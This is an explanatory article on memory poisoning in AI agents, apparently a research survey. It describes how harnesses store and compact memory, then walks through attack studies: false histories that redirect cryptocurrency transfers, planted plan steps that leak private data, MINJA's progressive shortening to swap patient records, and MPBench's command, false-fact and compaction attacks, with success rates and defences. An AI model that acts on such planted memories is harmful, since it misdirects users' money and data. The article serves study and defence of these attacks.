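# Memory poisoning in AI systems: attacks on what is written to memory, and their timing to context resets

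## How AI systems store memories and when they write them

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI systems that keep notes outside the model and read them back later. An attacker gets text of their choosing into those notes, and the text then affects what the system does in a later conversation, often long after the web page or email that carried it has left the model's context. How the attack works depends mostly on ordinary engineering choices, especially when the system writes notes and what it discards when it runs out of space.

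### Why a model needs memory outside its context window

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. It produces text from its parameters, which are fixed by training, and from its context window, the text it can read at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are word pieces. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles the text in the window for every call, runs the model's tool calls and manages memory. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness and counts memory among the harness's seven subsystems. When an assistant appears to remember something, the harness has put old text back into the context window.

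Context windows have grown. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) listed models with windows from 2,000 tokens, for the first Llama, to 200,000, for Yi-34B. GPT-4 could hold about 8,000 tokens at its release, or some 140 short chat messages. The coding agents in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of continuing software development, had windows of 200,000 or 272,000 tokens. But an agent that reads source files, web pages and the output of its own commands can fill even these. *MemGPT* gave two reasons to doubt that longer windows alone would solve this problem. The amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length, and models make poor use of the extra text even when it fits. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Compaction* still gives poor focus across a long history as a reason to shorten conversations.

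External memory is anything a system stores outside the model and the current context and reads back later, such as files, databases and saved summaries. Packer and colleagues tested how much it can help by asking models about something two people had discussed in one of five earlier chats. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly when it had only a lossy summary of those chats, and 92.5% with MemGPT, which let it search the full record. The questions asked for narrow details, which a summary is likely to drop, so the gap is better evidence of the weakness of summaries than of how much memory helps in everyday use.

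### One fact, from a conversation into storage and back

Suppose a user planning a work trip mentions in passing that she cannot eat shellfish. The model can use this remark for the rest of the conversation without any stored memory, because the remark is in the context window. Once the conversation ends, the remark is lost unless something has copied it to memory.

*ThinkFlow* (2026) briefly describes how Mem0, a widely studied memory system, copies information from a conversation into memory in two steps. A model first extracts the facts that look essential. For each fact, it then chooses whether to add a new entry, change an existing one, delete one or ignore the fact. The result might be a single line saying that the user does not eat shellfish. The model writes that line itself and may leave out details such as a related trip, the date and the user's own words.

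Three weeks later she opens a new session and asks for a restaurant for a client dinner. Nothing in the new context mentions shellfish, so the old line has to come from storage, and systems differ in how they retrieve it. A-Mem, another research design, compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and returns the notes nearest to the question. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, copies its saved memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) when a session starts, without searching it, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026). OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The line about shellfish is therefore present in every later Hermes session, whatever the subject, but appears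 in an OpenClaw session only if the model looks for it and the search finds it.

Dash and colleagues reduce all this to three parts and write a memory system as $\mathcal{M} = (S, W, R)$. $S$ is the store. $W$ is the write function, which turns a context into an update of the store. $R$ is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some subset of the stored entries. In the example, the context $C$ contains the planning conversation, $W$ produces the line about shellfish, and $R$ returns that line when the query concerns restaurants. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, use a slightly different notation that makes the passage of time explicit:

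$$M_{j+1} = F_M(M_j, C_j)$$

The memory at the start of each session depends on the memory at the start of the previous session and on everything that happened in between. The model's parameters do not change.

The important term is $C$, because it covers far more than the user's messages. The harness also puts web pages, documents, tool outputs and earlier memories into the same window. Neither formula includes a record of where each piece of text came from. A real system could add such a record, known as provenance, but Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for it in current agents, which retrieve entries from $S$ without checking their origin.

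### Facts, past tasks and procedures

A memory store holds different kinds of entries, and the damage a false entry can do depends on its kind. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as the line about shellfish or a company's travel policy. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out. For example, a record might say that the agent tried to book through one site, the payment failed, and a different site worked. An agent consults these records to repeat what worked and avoid what failed.

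Procedural memory holds step-by-step instructions that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. Hermes calls these procedures skills. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as a higher-impact target than facts or records of experience, because procedures direct what the agent does, while facts and records only inform its reasoning. That seems generally right, though a false fact about where to send invoices could do as much harm as a false step in a procedure.

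### What starts a write, and what decides its content

Dash and colleagues distinguish four "write channels", the routes by which a memory can reach the store. For each channel, they ask what triggers the write and what has authority over the content.

The simplest trigger for a memory write is an explicit instruction. For example, a user asks the assistant to remember that she cannot eat shellfish, and the assistant stores that statement. The instruction both starts the write and determines its content, with no further reasoning by the model. Dash and colleagues call this a direct write. However, the model receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish an instruction from a sentence in a document that looks like one. OpenClaw's documentation, in a copy that darkfire514 posted on Hugging Face, tells the model to write things down if "someone" asks it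 to remember them, but does not specify that this person must be the user.

A developer can put a standing policy in the system prompt that tells the model to save whatever meets some description. Any incoming text can then trigger a write without a request, and the model judges whether the text fits the policy and what to store. The policy in the copied OpenClaw documentation tells the model to save decisions, preferences and durable facts in one long-term file, and day-to-day notes in a file for each date. The user's passing remark about shellfish would probably reach memory this way. Dash and colleagues consider the vagueness of such policies a weakness in itself, because false information can seem just as relevant as true information.

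Compaction replaces earlier context with a shorter summary. When the context reaches some limit or the session ends, the harness has the model consolidate what has happened so far. The wording of the compaction prompt and the model's way of summarising together determine what survives. Dash and colleagues discuss summaries that go into persistent memory. Many coding agents only carry the summary forward within the same session, but it serves much the same purpose, because the model keeps working from it after the original text has left the context window.

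Last, an agent may turn a completed task into a procedure. The trigger is an event in the work itself: the agent followed a new sequence of steps, recovered from an error, took a correction from the user or simply finished the job. The agent then judges that the episode is reusable and chooses what goes into the procedure on that basis. Hermes has this channel and OpenClaw does not. If the user asks for a procedure, Dash and colleagues classify the write as an explicit instruction, even though the stored file may look the same.

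Writes by standing policy, by compaction and from completed tasks are all inferred writes, in which the model's reasoning shapes the content. These categories can overlap in practice. When an OpenClaw session nears compaction, the harness inserts a silent turn, which the user normally doesn't see, reminding the model to save any durable information first. A token threshold triggers the write, as in compaction, but the model chooses the content much as it would under a standing policy. The distinction still matters because the channels give an attacker different targets. In tests by Dash and colleagues, between 8% and 85% of attempts reached memory, depending on the attack and the agent.

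### What happens when the context runs out

A context reset is any event in which a system cuts, summarises or discards its working context. Truncation drops part of the context, usually the oldest, without replacing it. Compaction replaces text with a summary. When a session ends, the whole context is removed and only what was saved to external memory remains.

MemGPT, which later became the Letta platform, combined most of the elements that present systems use. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes it as the foundational work in this line. Packer and colleagues borrowed the idea from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine contains. They divided the context window into fixed system instructions, a small block of notes that the model could edit, and a queue of recent messages. The queue began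 with a running summary of all the messages that had already left it. Outside the window, one database kept every message and another held longer texts that the model selected to save.

MemGPT reset its context in two stages. When the context reached a warning level, for example 70% of the window, the harness inserted a message warning that space was short, and the model could then select important information to save. At a higher level, for example 100%, the harness removed a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and generated a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The remark about shellfish could survive this in the editable notes if the model had saved it, or in the summary if the summariser had kept it. Either way, it would remain word for word in the message database, where the model could retrieve it only by searching. After several resets, the running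 summary is a summary of summaries, and an early mistake may have been copied forward several times.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) gives the most detailed account of more recent practice. It examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and identifies seven strategies for handling a full context. One agent, mini-swe-agent, has no strategy and crashes. SWE-agent truncates the context by leaving out all observations except the first and the latest few. Others prevent the context from filling by limiting how much text can build up, for instance by giving each stage of the work its own message list. Five agents (Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenCode) have a model write a summary once the token count passes a threshold. Gemini CLI then runs an extra turn in which the model checks whether the summary has lost anything critical. Cline lets the model itself request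 compaction.

Several of these differences matter for poisoning. Before it summarises, OpenCode replaces the output of old tool calls with short markers and keeps only the most recent 40,000 tokens. Web pages and documents usually arrive as tool output, so a planted sentence would often be removed then, unless the model had already repeated it in a message. OpenHands keeps the original events and changes only the view that the model receives, so an investigator could compare the two. Aider overwrites the old messages with the summary.

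A limitation of Rombaut's survey is that one person did all the analysis, using a language model to help navigate the code. That person later checked 296 claims, confirming 267 and correcting 19. The survey also relies on reading code, which shows what a system can do but not how it behaves in use. It excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the source was not public, though Barbaste and colleagues later examined a circulated copy.

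*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the vast majority of popular agents use summarisation in the same way as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the entire conversation and a fixed prompt to the model, then continues from the summary the model returns. *CTXAgent* (2026), citing Claude Code's documentation, reports that its harness first clears older tool outputs, then summarises when the context window is nearly full.

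Both companies also offer compaction to outside developers. Anthropic's service drops every message before the summary. Its default prompt tells the model to include anything helpful, such as the state of the work, next steps and what it has learned, but not to record who supplied each piece of information is never required. Some harnesses lose that information even before the summary is written. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) places five of the nine harnesses it tested in a class that flattens the conversation before summarising it. OpenAI's developer page, *Compaction*, describes an encrypted item instead of a readable summary, so developers cannot inspect it for planted text.

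The thresholds vary between products and versions. By default, Claude Code may also summarise a conversation while nobody is using it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

| System | When compaction starts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, version 2.1.50 | About 80% of a 200,000-token window, or 160,000 tokens | *SWE-Milestone* |
| Codex CLI, version 0.105.0 | About 90% of a 272,000-token window, or 245,000 tokens | *SWE-Milestone* |
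| Claude Code, idle session | 200,000 tokens by default, after about an hour without activity | *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* |
| Anthropic's service for developers | 150,000 input tokens by default; the minimum setting is 50,000 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's service for developers | A threshold that the developer sets; 200,000 tokens in the example | OpenAI |

These figures are only a rough guide to when a reset happens. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Code had a compaction window of 110,000 tokens and compacted at a median of 78,000. With the default setting and a different model, the median was 168,000. An attacker or defender who wants to predict a reset would have to measure the particular set-up.

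*TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in only 9.7% of the recorded coding sessions it analysed, with a higher share for Codex (18.4%) than for Claude (4.5%). Sessions with any compaction had 3.7 on average, and a few had more than thirty. The analysis inferred compaction from large, lasting drops in input size, so it would miss smaller cuts. Long jobs are therefore the main concern, and they also give an agent the most time to read outside material.

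After a compaction, the model rarely goes back to the original text. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) revives MemGPT's idea of having the harness warn the model that the context limit is near. The model then decides what to do, and the removed text stays available in an archive. Across four current models, the model reopened any of the archived text after only 3.5% to 18.6% of compactions. The measurement can miss some cases, so the true shares may be higher. Still, in most cases the model seems to work from whatever the summary contains.

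After a session ends, only what is in the external store remains, and Rombaut found that the 13 agents differ widely in what they store. Five keep no memory between sessions. Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write to an instruction file, which the harness loads into the system prompt of later sessions. OpenCode saves the complete session in a database so that the user can resume it. In Codex CLI, a background process uses one model to extract memories from recent sessions and another to merge them. The working model does not decide what to keep, so a person watching a Codex session for a command to save something would not see one.

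### Two related attacks and three attacker positions

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them. Yang and colleagues point out that, on its own, an injection lasts only as long as its text stays in the context. However, it can also be used to get something into memory.

Data poisoning alters a model's parameters by corrupting its training data, whereas memory poisoning alters only the text that the harness supplies.

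Studies of memory poisoning also differ in what access they assume the attacker has. Some assume access to the store, for example by someone who has broken into the database. This attacker can edit $S$ directly, without the write function, and only has to make sure that $R$ returns the false entry at a useful moment. Other studies assume the attacker is an ordinary user, who sends messages and relies on the system to store something harmful. This kind of attack matters most where several people share one memory, because one user's entries can appear in another's session.

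The weakest attacker controls only outside material. They publish a web page, send an email or edit a document, then wait for an agent to read it while doing someone else's task. Dash and colleagues study only this case. Their attacker cannot read or change the memory, alter the system prompt, pose as the user or see the agent's reasoning, and does not know which model is running. Yang and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions. Such an attack works only if the agent writes to memory while handling the material, the entry contains what the attacker wants, and a later session retrieves the entry and acts on it. If an experiment starts with the false entry already in memory, its success rate measures only the last of these steps, not how often a web page could have put the entry there.

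## Attackers who write to the store or send queries

An attacker with direct access to the store can rewrite the record of past conversations. The harness later puts this altered record into the context window as part of the agent's history.

### False histories in cryptocurrency agents

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tried this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS keeps one conversation history for all its users, sessions and connected apps in an external database. A plugin holds the private keys to the agent's wallet, and the model never sees them. But the model decides, partly from the stored history, when the plugin sends money and to which address.

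In one experiment, the researchers edited the database of an agent that makes transfers on Cosmos, a blockchain network. They added an entry that looked like a standing instruction from the user to send future transfers to a different address. When a user then asked for an ordinary transfer to a named recipient, the agent sent the tokens to the attacker's address. The experiment used a test network, so nobody lost money. Someone who had broken into the database would have a reason to change the memory, because old conversations would not give them the keys but a false entry could get the agent to send them money.

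The researchers also planted a false history without editing the database directly. They sent the agent a Discord message containing an invented exchange in the format of ElizaOS's own records, surrounded by ordinary questions. The agent answered only the last question but stored the whole message. When someone later asked the agent on the social network X to make a transfer, it sent test funds to the attacker's address. The attack worked across platforms because both used the same memory.

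The researchers had earlier posted a plain request for money as a reply on X, and the agent had sent real ether. They stopped that attack by marking outside posts as data in the prompt and warning the model about harmful instructions, but the same measures did not stop the false history.

These were single demonstrations. To measure how often such attacks succeed, Patlan, Sheng and their colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks and 564 attacks. They compared a false memory with an indirect prompt injection that used the same core text but arrived in a tool's output. The table gives the share of attacks on trading tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The security prompt was an instruction to the model to be wary of risky content in its memory and tools.

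| Model | Prompt injection, default prompt | False memory, default prompt | Prompt injection, security prompt | False memory, security prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.5% | 94.6% | 55.1% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 96.2% | 21.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75.1% | 78.7% | 11.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.8% | 73.9% | 0.3% | 56.9% |

The false memory did better in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, task type and system prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never followed an injection in tool output, but it followed most of the false memories. A third system prompt, which required the user to confirm every transaction, reduced that rate to 35.9% on trading tasks but also made agents much less useful. GPT-4o completed 68 of 78 ordinary trading tasks with the default prompt and only 11 with the confirmation prompt, probably because nobody in the benchmark was there to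 confirm.

Patlan and colleagues attribute the gap to the trust that models place in their own history. That is plausible, but position may also account for part of the gap, because the benchmark puts the false memory right beside the user's request and the injection in a tool's output. The benchmark's rates also don't measure whether a false record would be stored and retrieved, because the record is inserted directly into the context.

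Training helped more than warnings did. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, on several thousand examples that included false memories, and the attack rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. They tested this only on single-step tasks, which are simpler than the ones in the table.

### Altered plans in web agents

Agents that keep no history between sessions may still be vulnerable to this kind of attack. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, studied two agents that browse the web for a user. Agent-E has a planner that divides the request into steps and a second component that carries them out in the browser. After each step, the planner checks progress against its stored plan. Browser-use has no separate planner and chooses each action based on the user's goal and a memory of what it has done so far.

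The researchers added steps to Agent-E's plan or entries to Browser-use's memory. They could not change the user's request, the web pages, the system prompt or the code. With Agent-E, the outcome depended heavily on the task:

- On questions of opinion, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 94.7% of runs when the added step related to the user's request. It even named a pop song as the most influential tech product.
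- It promoted the attacker's chosen product in 78.7% of runs.
- On questions of fact, it gave the attacker's false answer in only 18.7% of runs.

Attempts to steal private data worked more often when the added step fitted the plan. A bare instruction to send the user's address to an outside site never worked on Agent-E. A step related to the user's request worked in 35.6% of runs, and the rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker led up to the theft with an intermediate step that seemed useful. For example, if the user wants a recipe, the intermediate step might be to find nearby restaurants that serve the dish, for which the agent needs an address.

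In a second test, with 45 tasks on real websites, the researchers gave both agents warnings and marked the retrieved text as data. These measures stopped most prompt injections. The best altered plans still made Agent-E leak private data in 46% of cases, and the equivalent false memories made Browser-use leak it in 63%. A separate planner seems to help somewhat, though the two agents also differ in other ways.

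This attacker needs more access than the short list of permissions suggests, because it has to read the agent's state as well as write to it. In the second test, a language model wrote each injection using the agent's progress so far. As evidence that outsiders can reach such data, Patlan and colleagues cite a DeepSeek database of chat histories and access keys that the security company Wiz found open to the public in January 2025. They do not report that anyone changed its records. A malicious browser extension on the user's machine may be a more likely route.

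### How an ordinary user can plant a record with MINJA

AgentPoison, an earlier attack, requires write access to the agent's database, which most users don't have. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory.

The agents they attacked have experience memory. Each record pairs a user's question with the reasoning that the agent used to answer it. For a new question, the agent retrieves the records with the most similar questions and uses them as worked examples. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B. The ideal record would be

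$$(a_v,\ [b_{v,t},\ R_{a_t}])$$

where $a_v$ is a normal question about the victim $v$ (patient A), $R_{a_t}$ is the reasoning that would answer the same question about the target $t$ (patient B), and $b_{v,t}$ is a bridging step that connects them. The attacker can write only the question. The agent writes the reasoning, and it would never switch patients if it received only a normal question about patient A.

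Bridging steps give the agent a reason to switch, such as a supposed change in where the hospital keeps a patient's data. These steps come first in the record's reasoning, so an agent that follows the record as an example will make the false connection before doing anything else.

The attacker gets the agent to write the bridging step by adding an indication prompt to the normal question. This short text states the supposed change as a fact. The agent accepts it, reasons about the wrong patient and stores the result. But the question in the stored record includes the indication prompt, which the victim's question will not contain, so a similarity search is less likely to return the record.

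In progressive shortening, the attacker asks the question again and again, each time cutting more from the end of the indication prompt. The agent retrieves the earlier record as an example and repeats its reasoning, even though the question gives less reason for it. After four or five rounds, the indication prompt is gone but the agent still switches patients, so memory holds a harmful record whose question looks normal.

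Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three agents: EHRAgent, which answers questions about medical records; RAP, which shops on a simulated website; and a question-answering agent they built. The write success rate is the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced and stored the harmful reasoning. The attack rate is the share of the victim's later questions that the agent answered with that reasoning.

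| Agent | Model | Data | Write success rate | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | GPT-4 | MIMIC-III (patients) | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent | GPT-4 | eICU (medications) | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP | GPT-4 | Webshop | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP | GPT-4o | Webshop | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4 | MMLU | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o | MMLU | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, 98.2% of writes and 76.8% of attacks succeeded. Storing a record was easy partly because of how the agents decide what to keep. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent saved every completed query. RAP saved only queries that the user judged successful, but during an attack the attacker is the user. Performance on unrelated questions fell by ten percentage points for the question-answering agent but barely changed for the medical and shopping agents, so the hospital or shop would have had little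 reason to notice the attack.

### A single message with InjecMEM

MINJA takes many queries, and the attacker has to know a specific term the victim will use, such as a patient number. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets a whole topic, such as health, with one message. Its attacker cannot see or edit the memory and does not know how the system searches it. Unlike MINJA, *InjecMEM* requires full access to the model behind the agent, including its internal calculations.

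The message has two parts. The first is a long passage, which the researchers call an anchor, that mentions many common aspects of the topic so that the memory system files the message under that topic and returns it for later questions. The second is a short string of tokens that pushes the model towards a fixed answer. An algorithm finds this string by trying small changes and keeping those that make the answer more likely. It tests each candidate at different positions in many simulated contexts, because the attacker cannot predict which other memories will surround the string.

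On MemoryOS, a research memory system, the planted record came back for 46.5% of later questions on the topic, and the model gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate:

$$0.465 \times 0.766 \approx 0.356$$

The overall rate was 35.6% on MemoryOS and 18.1% on MemGPT, where both steps succeeded less often. These figures are much lower than MINJA's, but the attacker sent only one message. The record also became harder to retrieve as the memory grew. It was retrieved for about 61% of first questions on the topic, but only about 35% over the first fifty.

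The need for access to the model limits the attack more than the retrieval rates do. A string that Tian and colleagues optimised for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 worked on a fine-tuned copy of that model but never on the 3- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Optimising on two sizes together raised the rate on the 14-billion version to 64.2%. A string optimised for Qwen and Mistral had no effect on Llama, another family of open models. The method therefore suits agents built on open models, which anyone can download. An attacker cannot run the algorithm directly on a closed model.

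InjecMEM also depends on a memory system that keeps the original text, as MemGPT does. Mem0's rewriting would probably destroy a string that works only as an exact sequence of tokens. Tian and colleagues suggest that an attacker might adapt to such rewriting, but they did not test this.

### What legitimate records do to the attack

A hospital's agent would normally have answered many real questions before an attacker arrived. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested MINJA on a medical-record agent with and without such a history. With an empty memory, the attack rate was 62% for GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory held six legitimate records before the attack, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%.

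With GPT-4o-mini, the write success rate also fell, from 100% to 26.7%, because the agent now retrieved real records instead of the attacker's earlier ones and had nothing harmful to copy. With Llama, the agent still accepted nearly all the attacker's instructions but followed the real examples when it answered the victim. Doubling the attack queries from two to four made little difference. Letting the agent retrieve ten records instead of three raised the attack rate to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27.3% for Llama.

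Sunil and colleagues' experiment is too small to support their conclusion that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital system with millions of records. It used one pair of patients, one question and far fewer attack queries than the fifteen in the original study. It also compared questions by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into another, which is cruder than the embeddings that Dong and colleagues used.

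The original study had also varied the number of legitimate records. When the number of other users' queries, none of which concerned the victim, rose from 25 to 100, the attack rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU. On the shopping site with GPT-4o, it hardly changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, so other patients' records can displace the attacker's.

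Both studies fit a simple explanation. The agent retrieves only a few records, so an attack's success depends mainly on whether real records resemble the victim's question more closely than the attacker's do. The total size of the memory matters much less. Under this explanation, a patient with years of records would be fairly well protected, unlike one admitted yesterday. An attacker can also choose whom to target and when, so they could pick a patient who has few records.

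### Filters that reject too much or too little

Sunil and colleagues also tried to keep harmful records out. Their defence gives every candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, based on checks of the generated code, its relevance to the question, the presence of known attack phrases and the correctness of the answer. The agent stores only records with high scores, and the scores decline as the records age. The researchers ran 101 attack queries against the defence with two models, each serving as both agent and guard.

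With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidate records, including legitimate ones, which left the agent with no memory to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Better calibration of the threshold, which Sunil and colleagues call for, would not have helped in the Gemini run, because every accepted record, poisoned or not, had a perfect score of 1.0. The scoring failed even though it could compare answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a working hospital would not have.

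Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen incoming questions instead. A screening prompt written for the medical attack caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none of those aimed at the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 123 on MIMIC-III but also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate questions, which would make the agent almost unusable. On eICU, the general prompt caught 121 and flagged only 3 of 50 legitimate questions. A hospital would have to test such a filter on its own questions before relying on it.

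### Who could carry out these attacks

MINJA fits a workplace system best. Staff in a hospital or company may share an agent and its memory so that each person benefits from earlier work. Any of them, or anyone who steals one of their passwords, can then write records that colleagues will retrieve. Dong and colleagues say that shared memory is common in existing agents, but ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is a weak example because it concerns the use of people's data for training, which does not place one user's memories in another's conversation.

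A public bot is easier still to reach, because anyone on Discord or X can message it. The danger to other people depends on how the developer has arranged the bot's memory. ElizaOS kept one history for everybody, so a stranger's message could redirect someone else's money. If a bot kept a separate memory for each account, a stranger would affect only their own later sessions.

With a personal assistant, the owner is normally the only person who sends queries. An attacker would have to take over the owner's account, get into the device or cloud service that holds the memory, or find some other way to get text to the agent. In an example of the last route from Tian and colleagues, a compromised tool returns an email containing the attacker's message, and the agent stores it in a record that would remain even if the tool were repaired.

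## Outside documents that end up stored as memories

An attacker who controls only a web page, an email or a file relies on the agent to save the planted text as it normally saves memories. Dash and colleagues described six classes of such attacks and built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often each one works.

### Requests, facts, records and procedures

Suppose a user asks her assistant to compare hotels for a work trip, and one of the pages it reads belongs to an attacker. The most direct attack is to include a request on that page to remember something, such as that she always books with a certain chain. Dash and colleagues call this explicit command insertion. It works if the model treats a sentence on the page as an instruction from the user.

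In conditional command insertion, a page contains an instruction for the assistant to save an entry to memory once the user gives a common reply such as "yes". The assistant summarises the page and asks the user an ordinary question. When she answers "yes", the assistant saves the entry, though she was only replying to the question.

Salience-driven compaction poisoning depends on repetition. The attacker makes the same claim in several places, often in different words, and a model that summarises the context may treat the repeated claim as important. The attacker can also pad the text so that compaction happens while the claim is still in the context window.

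The other three classes need no request. In policy-conformant fact injection, the page states one false fact, such as which site employees of her company use to confirm their bookings, in the tone of ordinary documentation. If the system prompt tells the assistant to save useful facts, this looks like one. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a network guide gives an attacker's site as the usual place for staff to re-enter their passwords.

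In false precedent insertion, a file imitates an experience memory by describing a task that someone supposedly completed, with the steps taken and a successful outcome. One step serves the attacker, such as fetching a settings file from the attacker's server. An agent that stores the description as experience may repeat that step in a similar task, even though it never did the original one.

In skill-procedure insertion, the agent carries out the task, including the attacker's step, and then saves the whole sequence as a procedure. This attack applies only to Hermes, which doesn't inspect procedures before saving them and revises them after use. Dash and colleagues argue that these revisions could entrench the harmful step, because Hermes treats any step that ran without an error as valid and may build later steps on its output. MPBench doesn't test this, because it follows each entry into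 only one later session.

An agent could refuse every request in a document to remember something and lose very little, but it can't refuse every fact, record or procedure, because legitimate travel policies and solutions to problems also come from documents. A false fact contains no command for a filter to find, and the detectors that Dash and colleagues tried caught fewer attacks of this kind than attacks with explicit commands.

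### How MPBench counts a success

MPBench contains 3,240 test cases, 600 for each of the first five classes and 240 for procedures. Each case has a task for the agent, a document with planted text, the memory entry the attacker wants, and a question for a later session. The language model Llama-3.1-70B wrote these parts from templates. The tasks cover seven areas, including email, calendars, files and web browsing, and the attacker's aims range from stealing passwords to skewing recommendations. Dash and colleagues ran the cases on OpenClaw and Hermes with default settings. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B.

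After the first session, a language model acting as a judge inspects the memory. Let $t_i$ be the entry the attacker wants in case $i$, and $S_i'$ the store after the agent has processed the document. The write success rate over all $N$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, e\in S_i' : \mathrm{Judge}(e,t_i)=1\right]$$

The judge accepts a paraphrase if it has the same effect as the target. Dash and colleagues call this figure the attack success rate, although at that point the attack has changed only the memory.

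The second measurement uses only the $N'$ cases in which the write succeeded. In a new session, the user asks a question on the same subject as the planted entry, and the judge decides whether the agent's response $a_i$ follows the attacker's target. The retrieval success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(a_i,t_i)=1\right]$$

Because this second rate leaves out every failed write, a high value can accompany an attack that rarely works. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that influenced the later session. For compaction poisoning, the results are

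$$\text{Hermes: } 0.8517 \times 0.6986 \approx 0.595$$

$$\text{OpenClaw: } 0.4510 \times 0.1131 \approx 0.051$$

The attack therefore worked from start to finish in about 59.5% of attempts on Hermes and 5.1% on OpenClaw. Their write rates differed much less, at 85% and 45%.

### Why Hermes was easier to poison than OpenClaw

The table gives the write and retrieval success rates for each class, with their product in the "overall" columns. The averages give each class equal weight and cover five classes for OpenClaw and six for Hermes.

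| Attack | OpenClaw write | OpenClaw retrieval | OpenClaw overall | Hermes write | Hermes retrieval | Hermes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
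| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Procedure | – | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes and reads memory. Hermes is more permissive about what it saves, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that a short document can reach. It also loads its saved memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for it. On this account, the features that help Hermes with long jobs also make it easier to poison.

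The explanation for reading is convincing but incomplete. A Hermes session should have the planted entry in its context whichever attack produced it, yet the model acted on 92.76% of the entries from conditional commands and only 35.45% of the false precedents. The model must have ignored most of the false precedents even though they were in its context. Perhaps it treats a stored preference as an instruction and a record of past work as only a suggestion.

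The explanation for writing to memory is harder to check because Dash and colleagues didn't rerun the cases with a looser policy for OpenClaw or a higher limit for Hermes. Other differences between the two agents could account for part of the gap.

OpenClaw stored only about 50 of the 600 plain false facts, and only about three of those influenced the later session. Conditional commands got into its memory far more often than explicit ones, possibly because OpenClaw saved them right after a real reply from the user. That advantage nearly disappeared in the later session, where the overall rates were 9.4% for conditional commands and 8.1% for explicit ones.

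### Simulated delivery and a single model

In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the researchers put the document in the prompt beside the user's request, so the agent didn't have to open it. They labelled it as external data and told the agent not to trust it. The warning probably lowered the rates, but including a short document directly in the prompt probably raised them, because a real agent might skim the page, open a different one or read it among twenty others. In other cases, the agent received a file path or similar reference and fetched the content with a tool, but the published results don't separate the two kinds of delivery.

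None of the rates include the chance that the agent reads the document. An attacker can expect a person's assistant to see an email sent to that person, but can't choose who reads a web page. The later question also always matches the subject of the planted entry, so the retrieval rates apply only to sessions about that subject.

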